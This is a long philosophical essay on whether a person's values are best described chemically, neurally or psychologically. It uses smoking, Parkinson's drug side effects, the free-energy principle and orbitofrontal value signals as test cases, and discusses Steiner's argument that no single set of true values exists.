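# Which level of description fixes a person's values: chemistry, brain anatomy or psychology?

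## Levels of description and the idea of a person's true values

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, together with the generalisations that hold in that vocabulary. Chemists describe a human body in terms of molecules and concentrations, neuroscientists in terms of cells and circuits, and nearly everyone, in everyday life, describes a person in terms of beliefs, wishes and regrets. These descriptions can all be accurate at once, but the answer to what a person values seems to change with the vocabulary. Philosophers, neuroscientists and, more recently, people who want machines to learn human values disagree about whether any one answer is the correct one.

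A "level of description" is a way of talking about the world, and the phrase leaves open whether the world itself comes in layers. The philosopher Christian List distinguishes levels of description from levels of reality but models both in one formal framework, first in *Levels* (2019) and then in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2023). He uses the framework to ask, among other things, whether the levels form a single order with a fundamental level at the bottom.

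### One smoker, described three ways

A smoker may say she wants to stop and then light another cigarette. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, used a national household survey to estimate that 67.7% of the 28.8 million Americans who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. In the past year 53.3% had tried, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. These are self-reports, and people may give the answer that sounds respectable, but even allowing generously for that, millions of people are in her position.

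In a chemical description of a smoker, nicotine enters her blood through the lungs, her body clears it, and after a while she lights up again. According to the review *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, dependent smokers keep their plasma nicotine fairly steady through the waking day, between 20 and 50 nanograms per millilitre, by adjusting how often and how hard they smoke. *Comparative risk assessment of tobacco smoke constituents* cites a suggestion by Ashton and colleagues that smokers who switch to a stronger or weaker brand make up for about two-thirds of the difference in nicotine yield. Someone who had only this description and had to name something she values would probably name a concentration of nicotine. Writers on the pharmacology tend to describe smoking this way too. *Clinical Effects of Cigarette Smoking* links the urge to smoke with low blood nicotine, "as though smoking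 were a means to achieve certain nicotine level". The words "as though" matter because means and ends are not chemical terms.

The accuracy of this summary is disputed. People who smoke fewer than five cigarettes a day cannot keep a minimum level of nicotine in the blood all day, yet they report withdrawal symptoms. *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* treats this finding as a reason to drop the idea that smokers strive for a steady level, and to link how often they smoke to how soon withdrawal sets in. *Thwarting science by protecting the received wisdom on tobacco addiction* complained that nobody had directly tested whether smokers defend a threshold, by measuring withdrawal and blood nicotine together in people smoking freely. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* describes one trial in which people on the lowest-nicotine cigarettes were smoking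 roughly 25 to 40 per cent fewer of them after six weeks than people on ordinary ones. If they had been strictly regulating their nicotine, they would have smoked more. So even before we consider the smoker's wishes, the aim of smoking could be either to maintain a level of nicotine or to avoid withdrawal, and we cannot tell which from a blood reading alone.

In her brain, as *Smoking & autonomy* describes the process, nicotine binds to receptors and triggers the release of dopamine, a transmitter that reinforces the behaviour that led to it. The receptors stop responding under constant exposure, and craving begins when they recover during a spell without cigarettes. In the scanning experiment of *Neural substrates of propranolol-induced impairments in the reconsolidation of nicotine-associated memories*, smokers showed more activity in the striatum, a deep structure in the reward circuitry,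 when they looked at smoking pictures than at neutral ones. On this description she seems to value cigarettes, or whatever smoking cues lead her to expect, and her talk of quitting is also a product of her brain.

But the brain's reward regions do not always respond more strongly to things people say they want. In *The effects of approach bias modification on smoking cue-reactivity*, Motka, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 117 people who smoked about 18 cigarettes a day and had enrolled in a course to quit. Before the course, they viewed blocks of smoking pictures and neutral pictures in a brain scanner and rated the sentence "I want to smoke now" after each block. Their ratings were clearly higher after the smoking pictures. Yet in a separate joystick task, they pushed smoking pictures away faster than they pulled them closer. The dorsal striatum was less active for smoking pictures than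 for neutral ones, and the amygdala and nucleus accumbens, two other regions that researchers associate with reward, showed no difference. Six months later, 26 of the 117 counted as abstinent.

Of all this evidence, the scans deserve the least weight, because their split-half reliability (how well one half of the data agrees with the other) was poor, ranging from −0.36 to 0.28. Their results are not unusual, though. In *Disentangling craving‐ and valence‐related brain responses to smoking cues*, the pictures that provoked the most craving in smokers activated prefrontal and cingulate cortex but not the amygdala or ventral striatum. *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* pooled 51 drug-cue studies and found no significant clusters for the nicotine studies on their own. The joystick task and the ratings raise a different problem, which better scanners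 would not remove. Within about two weeks, the same people said they wanted a cigarette, moved pictures of cigarettes away from themselves, and signed up to quit. Anyone who wants to know what they valued has to decide which of these to count and what each one counts as.

The smoker's friends would say that she wants to quit, is tempted, gives in, and will be cross with herself tomorrow. On this description she values being free of cigarettes, and smoking this one is a lapse. An impatient friend might say that she can't want to quit very much. But that friend is also describing a person with aims, and would find it as odd as the others would to hear that what she really cares about is a nicotine level of 30 nanograms per millilitre.

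### Value, desire, preference

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from using words loosely. A value, as meant here, is something an agent cares about or treats as worth pursuing, whether or not it is good. A miser, for example, values money he will never spend. A desire is a state that inclines someone towards an outcome, and it can be brief and unwelcome, like the smoker's urge when a colleague takes out a lighter. A preference ranks one thing above another. At nine in the evening the smoker prefers a cigarette to an hour without one, and she also prefers a year without cigarettes to another year like the last. These preferences don't contradict each other, although she will find it hard to act on both.

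Many people would say that she desires the cigarette but values stopping. This doesn't settle anything yet, because the distinction between mere desires and real values is already part of the psychological description, and a blood test doesn't contain it. People use "her true values" to mean something stronger, a single correct set of values that she has regardless of how anyone models her.

### Why supervenience does not pick a level

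People on every side of this dispute can agree that the chemistry, the circuits and the wish to quit belong to one physical creature. Philosophers usually describe the connection as supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another if no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. The entry gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas, but it is not an El Greco. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that no two events could be alike in all physical respects but differ in some mental one.

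If the smoker's values supervene on the physical facts, then anyone physically identical to her, in identical surroundings, must also want to quit. The surroundings are included because some mental facts may depend on more than the brain. Similarly, in an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a piece of paper is a real dollar bill depends on who printed it and where, not just on the paper and ink.

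The supervenience of her values on the physical facts does not show that we should read her values off the physical description, for two reasons. First, supervenience is transitive. If her psychology supervenes on her neural facts, and those supervene on the chemical facts, then her psychology also supervenes on the chemistry, and on the physics below that. Because the relation holds at every step down, it does not single out any level. Second, supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, and nobody concludes that each is more basic than the other. Knowing that her values cannot vary while everything physical stays fixed does not tell us which values she has or in what terms to state them.

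The link in the other direction is looser still, because a single mental kind can have many different physical bases. Philosophers call this thesis multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the standard example of pain. Creatures whose states have nothing physical in common might all be in the same pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the more concrete example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. The desire to quit smoking may well be multiply realisable too. Two smokers can share it while their neurons differ in countless details, and one day it might occur in something without neurons. If so, the desire is not identical to any list of synapses, even though some arrangement of synapses underlies it in each smoker.

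*Multiple Realizability*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, includes objections to the multiple realizability thesis. One is that the supposedly diverse bases may share a physical or neural property that nobody has yet identified. Another is that one theory can reduce to another without each kind in the first matching a kind in the second. Even if the thesis is right, it shows that psychological terms capture a similarity between cases that lower-level terms describe differently, not that psychological terms describe a person's values correctly. A chemist could accept that the similarity is real but reply that the question was about something else.

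### Causes, evidence and what makes it true

"Where do her values come from?" can mean at least three things: what caused her values, what is evidence of them, or what makes it true that she has them. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. If a virus gives a patient a fever, the virus is the cause and a thermometer reading is evidence, but her abnormally high body temperature is what makes it true that she has a fever. She would still have one if the virus were a different one or the thermometer were broken.

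The dispute over levels is about what constitutes a person's values, or what makes it true that she has them. This is a different question from what caused them or what evidence there is for them. The causes of the smoker's wish to quit might include a cough, a parent's illness and a price rise, and the causes of her craving certainly include nicotine. The evidence includes what she says, what she buys, how she moves a joystick and how her cingulate cortex responds. Neither the causes nor the evidence yet explain what it is *for her to have* the wish. The phrase "in virtue of" can obscure this difference because people use it both for causes and for what constitutes a thing, as when they say that a table is solid in virtue of the relations among its atoms. A discovery about dopamine can be important news about causes and still leave the constitutive question unanswered.

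### The argument against true values

The case for thinking that the question has no single answer goes like this:

1. Nobody can ascribe values to a person except under some description of her.
2. Different descriptions yield different values.
3. No description has a special claim to be the right one.
4. So there is no single set of true values.

The modern source is Charlie Steiner, who writes about how a machine could learn what people want. He started from Goodhart's law, the observation that when people push hard on a measurable proxy for what they want, the two diverge. This wording assumes that people want some definite thing. Steiner (2021), in *Goodhart*, rejects that assumption. He argues that humans are physical systems, and that to infer a human's preferences one must first choose a model of the human and her environment. Even the exact state of his own brain "still leaves room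 for different inferences about what I want". In his view, several models of the same system can be acceptable without any one of them being the correct one, and a set of inferred values can be compared only with other inferred sets.

Steiner supports premise 1 most clearly in *The AI is the model*, with the example of a man who wants to go to the gym. A description of the man's atoms contains no gym. To find the desire, one needs an abstract model of him as someone with wants, and that model must also include abstractions for the things he wants. The same applies to the smoker, since neither "quitting" nor "gym" is a chemical term. Steiner adds that there is no One True Level of Abstraction, which is premise 3.

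One could object that the smoker's values exist even if they are hard, perhaps hopelessly hard, to infer. This objection defeats a careless version of the argument, but Steiner's version is harder to dismiss because he supposes that the brain data are already complete and that a choice between readings of her values remains. Given the lesson of the dollar bill, it is safest to suppose that the data on her surroundings and history are complete too. If a choice remains even then, more data will not remove it. This is compatible with supervenience, despite first appearances, because a perfect duplicate of the smoker would have whatever values she has. If several readings of her values are acceptable, the same readings are acceptable for the duplicate.

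Premise 2 needs a more careful reading than its wording suggests, because the argument works only if the answers from different levels exclude one another. Suppose she values nicotine according to the chemical description and freedom from it according to the psychological one. Someone could list both, add that she is torn, and call the list her true values. The argument also fails if the lower-level descriptions yield no values, because then nothing conflicts with the psychological answer. Physics and body chemistry, brain anatomy, and everyday talk about choices and regrets must therefore each be checked in turn to see whether they yield values.

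Premise 1 depends on the rules that people have proposed for deriving beliefs and desires from physical facts, the best known being Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. If one of those rules needed no prior choice of how to view the person, the premise would be false. Premise 3 faces two challenges. The first is that a good trade-off between simplicity and fit might rank the descriptions independently of anyone's choice. The second is that one level, most plausibly the psychological, is privileged over the others. The step to 4 matters most in metaethics, where many theories of what is good for a person, or of what she ought to do, start from what she values and assume that there is a fact about what she values.

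## Values read from physics and body chemistry

A physical description of a person includes many events but no obvious way to tell which of them she is aiming at. A burning match produces carbon dioxide and water, but nobody thinks it is trying to. Finding values in physics or chemistry therefore requires a rule, stated only in physical or chemical terms, for which events in a body count as pursuing something. A rule that relied on what the person believes or regrets would be using a psychological description to identify her values.

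### What the body regulates

The quantities that a body holds steady are the most promising place to start. In a healthy adult, core temperature stays near 37 °C, arterial blood pH stays between about 7.35 and 7.45, and fasting blood glucose stays at roughly 4 to 5.5 millimoles per litre.

After a meal, glucose passes from the gut into the blood. Beta cells in the pancreas take some of it up, and the more they take up, the more insulin they release. Insulin makes muscle and fat cells absorb glucose and makes the liver store it, which lowers the level in the blood. As the level falls, the beta cells release less insulin. If it drops too far, other pancreatic cells release glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose into the blood. Engineers call this a negative feedback loop because a departure in either direction sets off a process that reverses it.

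This suggests a definition on which a person values keeping a quantity within a range if her body contains a loop that counteracts departures from it. The definition doesn't refer to beliefs or desires, and a physiologist could test whether someone meets it. It also allows for failure, since a loop can fail to keep the quantity in range. It gets some cases nearly right. Someone who holds her breath soon wants air more than anything else, mainly because carbon dioxide, which breathing regulates, builds up in her blood.

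But a chemical loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for the matching value. Her body also regulates the calcium in her blood, and she may never have thought about calcium. A person with type 1 diabetes, by contrast, measures her glucose and injects insulin herself because her immune system has destroyed her beta cells. She is one of the few people who care about keeping blood glucose within a range, and she cares because her body has stopped doing it for her. There is still a loop, but it now runs through her reading of a meter, her belief about what the number means and her wish to stay out of hospital, so the description is no longer a chemical one.

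Fever poses a different problem for the definition. During an infection, signals from the immune system raise the temperature that the brain defends. The patient shivers until she reaches, say, 39 °C, and her body then resists cooling. By the definition, she values being at 39 °C, yet she takes paracetamol to lower her temperature. The loop does produce a desire, since she wants a blanket while the fever is climbing. But she wants the blanket to feel warm, and one that did this without changing her temperature would suit her just as well.

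The definition is also too broad. A toilet cistern has a float that closes a valve when the water reaches a certain height, and nobody thinks the cistern cares about the height. A defender could count only the loops of living things, or only those that draw on the whole creature's behaviour. These restrictions may be sensible, but they need a reason. The obvious one is that they bring the definition closer to what people care about, but that is what the definition was supposed to help us find out.

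It is also not always clear what a feedback loop regulates. Fasting blood glucose stays near 5 mmol/L because opposing processes balance there, and no part of the pancreas stores that number. An engineer could model the system with or without a target and make the same predictions. The dispute over whether smokers maintain a nicotine level or avoid withdrawal arose from the same ambiguity.

### The free-energy principle

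A more ambitious approach is to look for one principle that covers everything alive. The best known is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Friston claims that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

The argument starts with a boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of states, such as those of the sense organs and muscles, that stands between the inside of a system and the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the state of the inside tells us nothing further about the outside. Next, a system that lasts must keep to a limited range of states. A fish spends its life in water, so the sensations of lying on a river bank are improbable for a fish. The "surprise" of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is how probable that state is for that sort of creature, and improbable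 states have high surprise. Free energy adds a second term:

F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures the gap between the creature's implicit guess about what is causing its sensations and the best guess that probability theory allows. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise, and a creature that keeps F low keeps its surprise low too. It can keep F low by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by changing what it senses, which corresponds to action, as when the fish swims back to deep water.

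One way to read values from physics is to say that a creature prefers the states that are probable for it. This definition would cover body temperature and blood glucose as special cases, and it would apply to bacteria as well as people.

The trouble is that the proposed reading also covers so much else. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a defence of the principle, argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, in the appropriate sense, and concedes that the principle applies "vacuously" to some of them, including linear stochastic systems. A bead on a spring, jostled by water molecules, is a system of this kind. The bead is usually near the spring's resting point, so on the proposed reading it prefers to be there. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), another defence, similarly claims that essentially all systems have Markov blankets as the number of dimensions grows. A physicist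 who wants a general theory may welcome this breadth, but it is a serious drawback in a test for values, because we cannot use a test that the bead passes to identify what is special about the things a person cares about.

Other critics think the principle covers too little. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket and so fall outside the principle. *One person's modus ponens* is a reply to them. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) sets out the conditions a system must meet, including that its next state must not depend on its history, and casts doubt on whether brains meet them. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved by counterexample that the original free energy lemma is wrong when taken at face value. They also found that different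 papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways, but they did not think these problems rule out the general idea. Flames and organisms are also difficult cases because their boundaries move and matter passes through them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) tries to handle such cases with blankets that change over time.

Neither reading of the principle helps with values, because the strict one may not apply to a person's brain at all and the loose one applies to nearly everything. The 2025 paper also reports the criticism that many interesting systems appear to have many Markov blankets. If a cell, an organ and a whole person each have one, somebody has to choose a boundary, and therefore a level, before asking what the thing inside it prefers.

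A proponent could fairly answer that nobody designed the free-energy principle to detect values. The *Walkthrough* compares it with the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist postulate almost any starting formula and derive the motion that follows, but doesn't determine which formula describes our world. Similarly, the facts about which states are probable for a given person have to come from outside the free-energy principle, and those are the facts that matter for values. A man with chronic back pain is in pain on most days, so pain is a probable state for him. A theorist could reply that the relevant probabilities are those in the man's own model of how his life should go, where pain may well be improbable. But the theorist could have asked the man how he thinks his life should go without using the principle.

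### "Wants to emit CO2"

Steiner, whose argument against true values appeared earlier, makes the same objection informally with an example. He imagines a machine that builds the most accurate model of the world it can, then looks for human values in that model's terms. He expects it to produce findings as strange as "Charlie wants to emit CO2".

If the machine ascribes to a man whatever aim best fits his physical effects on the world, producing carbon dioxide is a strange but excellent candidate. An adult breathes out roughly a kilogram of it a day, asleep or awake, whatever his mood, and he usually emits a good deal more if he drives to work or heats his house. Wanting to see a sister who lives far away is a poor predictor by comparison, because he is often too busy to visit her. With a sufficiently fine-grained model, as Steiner notes, the machine could conclude that people want to follow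 the laws of physics.

A generalisation about a body can be simple and reliable because it describes a by-product. People emit carbon dioxide because they burn food to stay alive, and they would emit it just as regularly if they all hated it. One way to tell a by-product from an aim is to remove it and see whether the person tries to restore it. A closed-circuit rebreather chemically absorbs the carbon dioxide a diver exhales, so almost none reaches the water, and divers don't look for another way to release it.

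This test works well for ruling out emission, and it uses only behaviour, so a physicist could adopt it. But it doesn't rule out the concentration of carbon dioxide in the diver's blood. If carbon dioxide builds up, he breathes harder, and if that fails he heads for the surface. His body does work to keep the level down, by whatever means it has. By this test, then, he values a certain concentration of dissolved carbon dioxide, though he would say he wants to breathe or to get home. To rule out the concentration, we have to consider what he has in mind, which takes us beyond physics.

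In *the artificial intentional stance*, Steiner considers whether the machine could keep its physical model and add a rule that the man is a special object with desires. His example is someone who wants to eat a strawberry. He thinks this fails for the same reason as in his gym example, because a machine that describes the man as an agent and the strawberry as a collection of molecules still cannot state what he wants.

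### Drugs that change what people pursue

A much better argument for chemistry than any of these is that changing someone's chemistry can change what she pursues. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that make dopamine, and movement becomes slow and stiff. Dopamine agonists are drugs that act on dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors classify as impulse control disorders.

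*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) reports on 3,090 patients, each assessed once. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose patients at random from those attending scheduled appointments at specialist centres in the United States and Canada, and a manufacturer supported the work. The interviewers did not know which drugs a patient was taking. In the results first presented at a conference, as MDedge reported, 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had a current impulse control disorder, against 7% of the others. The rates were 3.5% and 1.6% for pathological gambling, and 7.2% and 2.9% for compulsive buying. Doctors had prescribed the drugs as part of ordinary care, not at random, so the two groups may have differed in other respects.

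Later studies have found a similar gap. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) used a single question from a standard rating scale and found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients taking agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Among the patients, the risk rose with the dose of agonist. According to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson’s*, the British drugs regulator has confirmed that it will change the label for these side effects from "rare" to "common".

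The best evidence on dose comes from a study that followed patients over time. In *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) followed 412 French patients for up to six years, all within five years of diagnosis at the start. Nearly half (47.6%) had an impulse control disorder at some point. Disorders were more common with higher average daily doses of agonists and with longer use, but levodopa, the other main dopamine treatment, showed no such association. Among patients who stopped taking agonists, the rate of disorders no longer differed significantly from that of people who had never taken them. Among those who only cut the dose, even by more than half, the rate stayed high. This partly reflects the fact that doctors often cut a dose because a patient has started gambling.

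The amount of dopamine agonist in a patient's blood is at most weakly related to impulse control. In *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, Staubo, Fuskevåg and colleagues (2025) took three blood samples in one day from each of 100 patients and compared the drug levels with scores on an impulse control questionnaire. For ropinirole, the correlation between total exposure over the day and the score was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in the patients' ranking. For pramipexole, the correlation was 0.03.

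### From dose to value

The argument for chemistry would then be that some patients begin to gamble when they start an agonist, and the gambling tends to fade when they stop, though nobody has argued with them or offered them anything in between. What they pursue therefore varies with the dose, so chemistry fixes it, and a good enough chemist could read their values from their bodies.

The first step is well supported, even without random assignment. The second step confuses causing with constituting, a distinction drawn earlier with the fever and the virus. Suppose a woman learns by letter that she has inherited some money. She starts looking at houses, and the larger the sum in the letter, the larger the houses. Data from many such heirs could show a dose-response curve. The letter caused the change in what she pursues, but it doesn't constitute her values.

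A defender of chemistry could object that the letter gave her a reason, while the drug gives nobody a reason to gamble. That difference matters a great deal for whether we hold a patient responsible for his losses, but it doesn't show that the drug is part of what his values consist in rather than a cause of them. A knock on the head can also change a person's aims permanently without giving them a reason, and those aims don't consist in the knock.

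If wanting to gamble were just a matter of having enough agonist in the blood, everyone with enough would want to gamble and nobody else would. But in Weintraub's figures, 83% of the patients on agonists had none of the four current disorders, and 7% of those not on agonists had at least one. A defender can correctly reply that patients differ in the rest of their chemistry, such as their receptors and synapses, and that two patients who matched in all of it, and in their surroundings, would want the same things. But this is only supervenience again, which does not single out a level. So if "chemistry" means the drug, the evidence shows only a cause, and if it means the whole chemical state of the body, the claim never depended on the drug studies.

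The studies also depend on the psychological description, because researchers identified the disorders by asking people about urges, spending and attempts to stop. Gambling, shopping, eating and sex belong on one questionnaire because people enjoy them and can find them hard to resist. They have little in common chemically that would justify grouping them. So far, the chemical description has provided causes for changes in what people pursue, but not a different list of what they value. At least for chemistry, this weakens the second premise of the argument against true values, which is that different descriptions yield different values.

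### How patients and families describe it

Even when the drug is known to be the cause, it isn't obvious whether it gave the patient new values or just made it harder for him to act on the ones he already had. The name "impulse control disorder" suggests the second, but patients describe both.

Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed nine people with Parkinson's about their hypersexuality, which most of them blamed on a dopamine agonist. One man, talking about going into a massage parlour, said "I'm interested in things that I was never interested in before" and, in the same answer, "I had to fight with myself". He was describing both a new interest and his resistance to it. Nine people who agreed to talk about an embarrassing subject are not a representative sample, but the point here needs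 only one person who described both.

Other accounts describe a change in the whole person. A patient with restless legs syndrome, which doctors also treat with these drugs, titled a published account *‘You never told me I would turn into a gambler’*. In a BBC report that appears in GoTranscript's *Calls grow to update UK warnings on dopamine drugs*, a son remembers his father, a retired teacher, as "incredibly straight-laced" and averse to risk before the medication. Families are often well placed to make this kind of before-and-after comparison.

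People with Parkinson's disease are not always well placed to recognise an impulse control disorder in themselves. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, gave the same questions to 42 patients and to someone close to each of them. The answers agreed on average, but scores within a pair could differ by as much as 19 points in either direction, when the typical patient scored 5. Five patients scored high enough to count as having a disorder, and the other person's answers agreed in only two of those cases. The researchers speculate that people with the most severe problems may hide them. Patients can also miss the cause. In a Swedish survey by Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025), *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, 24 of 43 patients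 had noticed for themselves that the behaviour was connected with their medication, while the others may have taken it for an ordinary new interest, such as shopping.

Learning about the drug often changes how a patient describes the episode afterwards. A woman who had thought of herself as a keen shopper may decide that the tablets caused her shopping, and disown it. Her blood contained the same amount of ropinirole whichever description is correct, so measuring it would not tell her whether she was right to disown the shopping. Some neuroscientists think that dopamine makes people want things more without making them enjoy those things more, which would explain why someone might keep buying things that give her no pleasure. But that explanation is about particular brain circuits, which body chemistry alone does not describe.

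## Values read from brain anatomy

The brain is a more promising place to look for values than the blood, because it could hold a separate signal for each thing a person might pursue. The strength of each signal could be how much she values that thing. Many neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind choices, think that certain circuits compute a number for each option on a single scale, and that people usually choose the option with the highest number. If so, someone who knew how neurons encode these numbers could read a person's values from her brain without asking her.

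### Measuring what juice is worth to a monkey

Nobody can directly observe how much something is worth to someone, so neuroeconomists infer it from trade-offs. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) gives the example of a customer who would be equally happy with one scoop of chocolate ice cream or two of vanilla. If each extra scoop is worth as much to her as the one before, a scoop of chocolate has twice the subjective value of a scoop of vanilla.

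Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, applied this method to monkeys. On each trial, a monkey looked at the centre of a screen while two offers of juice appeared, one on each side, and then it moved its eyes to the one it wanted. When the amounts were equal, the monkey generally took the juice it preferred, which the researchers called A. When they offered enough of juice B against one drop of A, it switched. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices, and the point where the monkey was equally likely to choose either juice gave the exchange rate. In one example, a drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B. The value of any offer, in drops of B, is then:

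value of *a* drops of A = 4.1 × *a*

value of *b* drops of B = *b*

If the monkey has to choose between one drop of A and three of B, the values are 4.1 and 3, so it should usually take A.

The researchers recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. The activity of 505 of them (54%) varied with what was on offer, while fewer than 5% responded to where the juices appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain that some of these 505 cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer (3 in the example, for a cell that followed B) and some followed the value of the chosen juice (4.1). Others registered only which juice the monkey had chosen, regardless of the amount, so fewer than 54% of the cells tracked value.

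Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a cell's response to apple juice in the orbitofrontal cortex usually doesn't depend on whether the alternative is grape juice or water. This matters because a person who chooses by values that stay the same whatever the alternative cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

However, the cells adjust to the range of values available. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that the same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and between cars in the afternoon, and that a neuron's firing rate has an upper limit. A given firing rate therefore stands for different values in different settings, and an observer can't read a value from it without knowing the range of options the person is currently choosing among.

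### Human brains

In people, researchers mostly have to rely on scans, which are much less precise than recordings from single cells. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 206 scanning studies, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable found that activity rose with subjective value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, and in the ventral striatum. In the anterior insula and some other regions, activity rose for both good and bad outcomes, so those regions may respond to how much is at stake rather than to how good the outcome is.

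People in such studies valued many different things. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions the idea of a common currency but reports that the same regions respond to amounts of money, pleasant smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also cite a study of hypothetical moral choices, in which people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. Value signals may therefore extend well beyond food and drink, although choosing how to rescue imaginary people is very different from caring about strangers.

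Brain activity that correlates with a choice need not contribute to it. The best evidence that it does contribute comes from interfering with the cells. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. According to Washington University in St. Louis, this changed how appealing the monkeys found each option and led them to choose differently. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without altering the value of either. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which people with orbitofrontal damage more often chose one food over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first than other people did.

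The evidence from rats is less favourable to the theory that the orbitofrontal cortex signals value. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) gives its result in its title. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (2021), Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum note that animals can make simple choices without the region when they have already experienced what each option is worth. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, such as what leads to what, which an animal can use to predict value and much else. Defenders of the value theory can answer that the rat's orbitofrontal cortex may not correspond closely to a monkey's or a person's. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review of theories about the region, still sets out substantial evidence for the value theory.

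### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that activity in this region rises and falls with value, but doubt that the brain normally computes value at all. They use "value" to mean an amount on a common scale that an option has by itself, not just in comparison with the alternatives.

One reason given for doubting that the brain assigns each option an overall value is that people can choose without one. A very thirsty person will take an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are close. Rules like these explain many odd patterns in human choice, including some circular ones, without assigning an overall value to anything.

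An animal can also learn what to do without learning what its options are worth. Hayden and Niv give an example from reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards by trial and error. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After each action, the learner compares the juice it got with the average it expects in that situation. It becomes more likely to repeat the action if it got more than that, and less likely if it got less. It may end up always choosing the third action, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other choice would get it more juice, but an observer who had only these four numbers would think the fourth action was as bad as the first.

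People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and which of another two was less likely to bring a punishment. They then had to choose between the option that was less likely to bring a reward and the one that was less likely to bring a punishment. They tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other within each pair, and carried on doing so, but not if they had been tracking value.

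The most awkward objection to reading values from neurons is what Hayden and Niv call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Researchers identify value neurons by checking their activity against choices. But experimenters can make people prefer an item by drawing attention to it, which should not change what the item is worth. Researchers cannot distinguish value neurons from preference neurons because they have no independent measure of value for cases where value and preference differ.

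Hayden and Niv suggest what better evidence would look like. If two pictures each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, the response to both together should match the response to a single picture that promises 0.2 millilitres. As far as they knew, nobody had tested whether responses add up in this way. Ideally, the response would also stay the same when preferences shift for reasons unrelated to value.

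Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys bundles of two juices in different proportions. Some neurons responded in the same way to bundles with different contents, provided the monkey liked them equally. This is hard to explain if the neurons were only registering which juices were on offer. But the monkeys' choices determined which bundles counted as equal, so the experiment does not separate value from preference.

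Defenders also dispute how to read some of the older data. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv take this to suggest that the neurons encode a relative preference, which results from a comparison rather than feeding into one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the neurons encode a value and had adjusted to the range of values on offer. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) goes further and treats the recordings and stimulation results as validation the concept of value had long needed.

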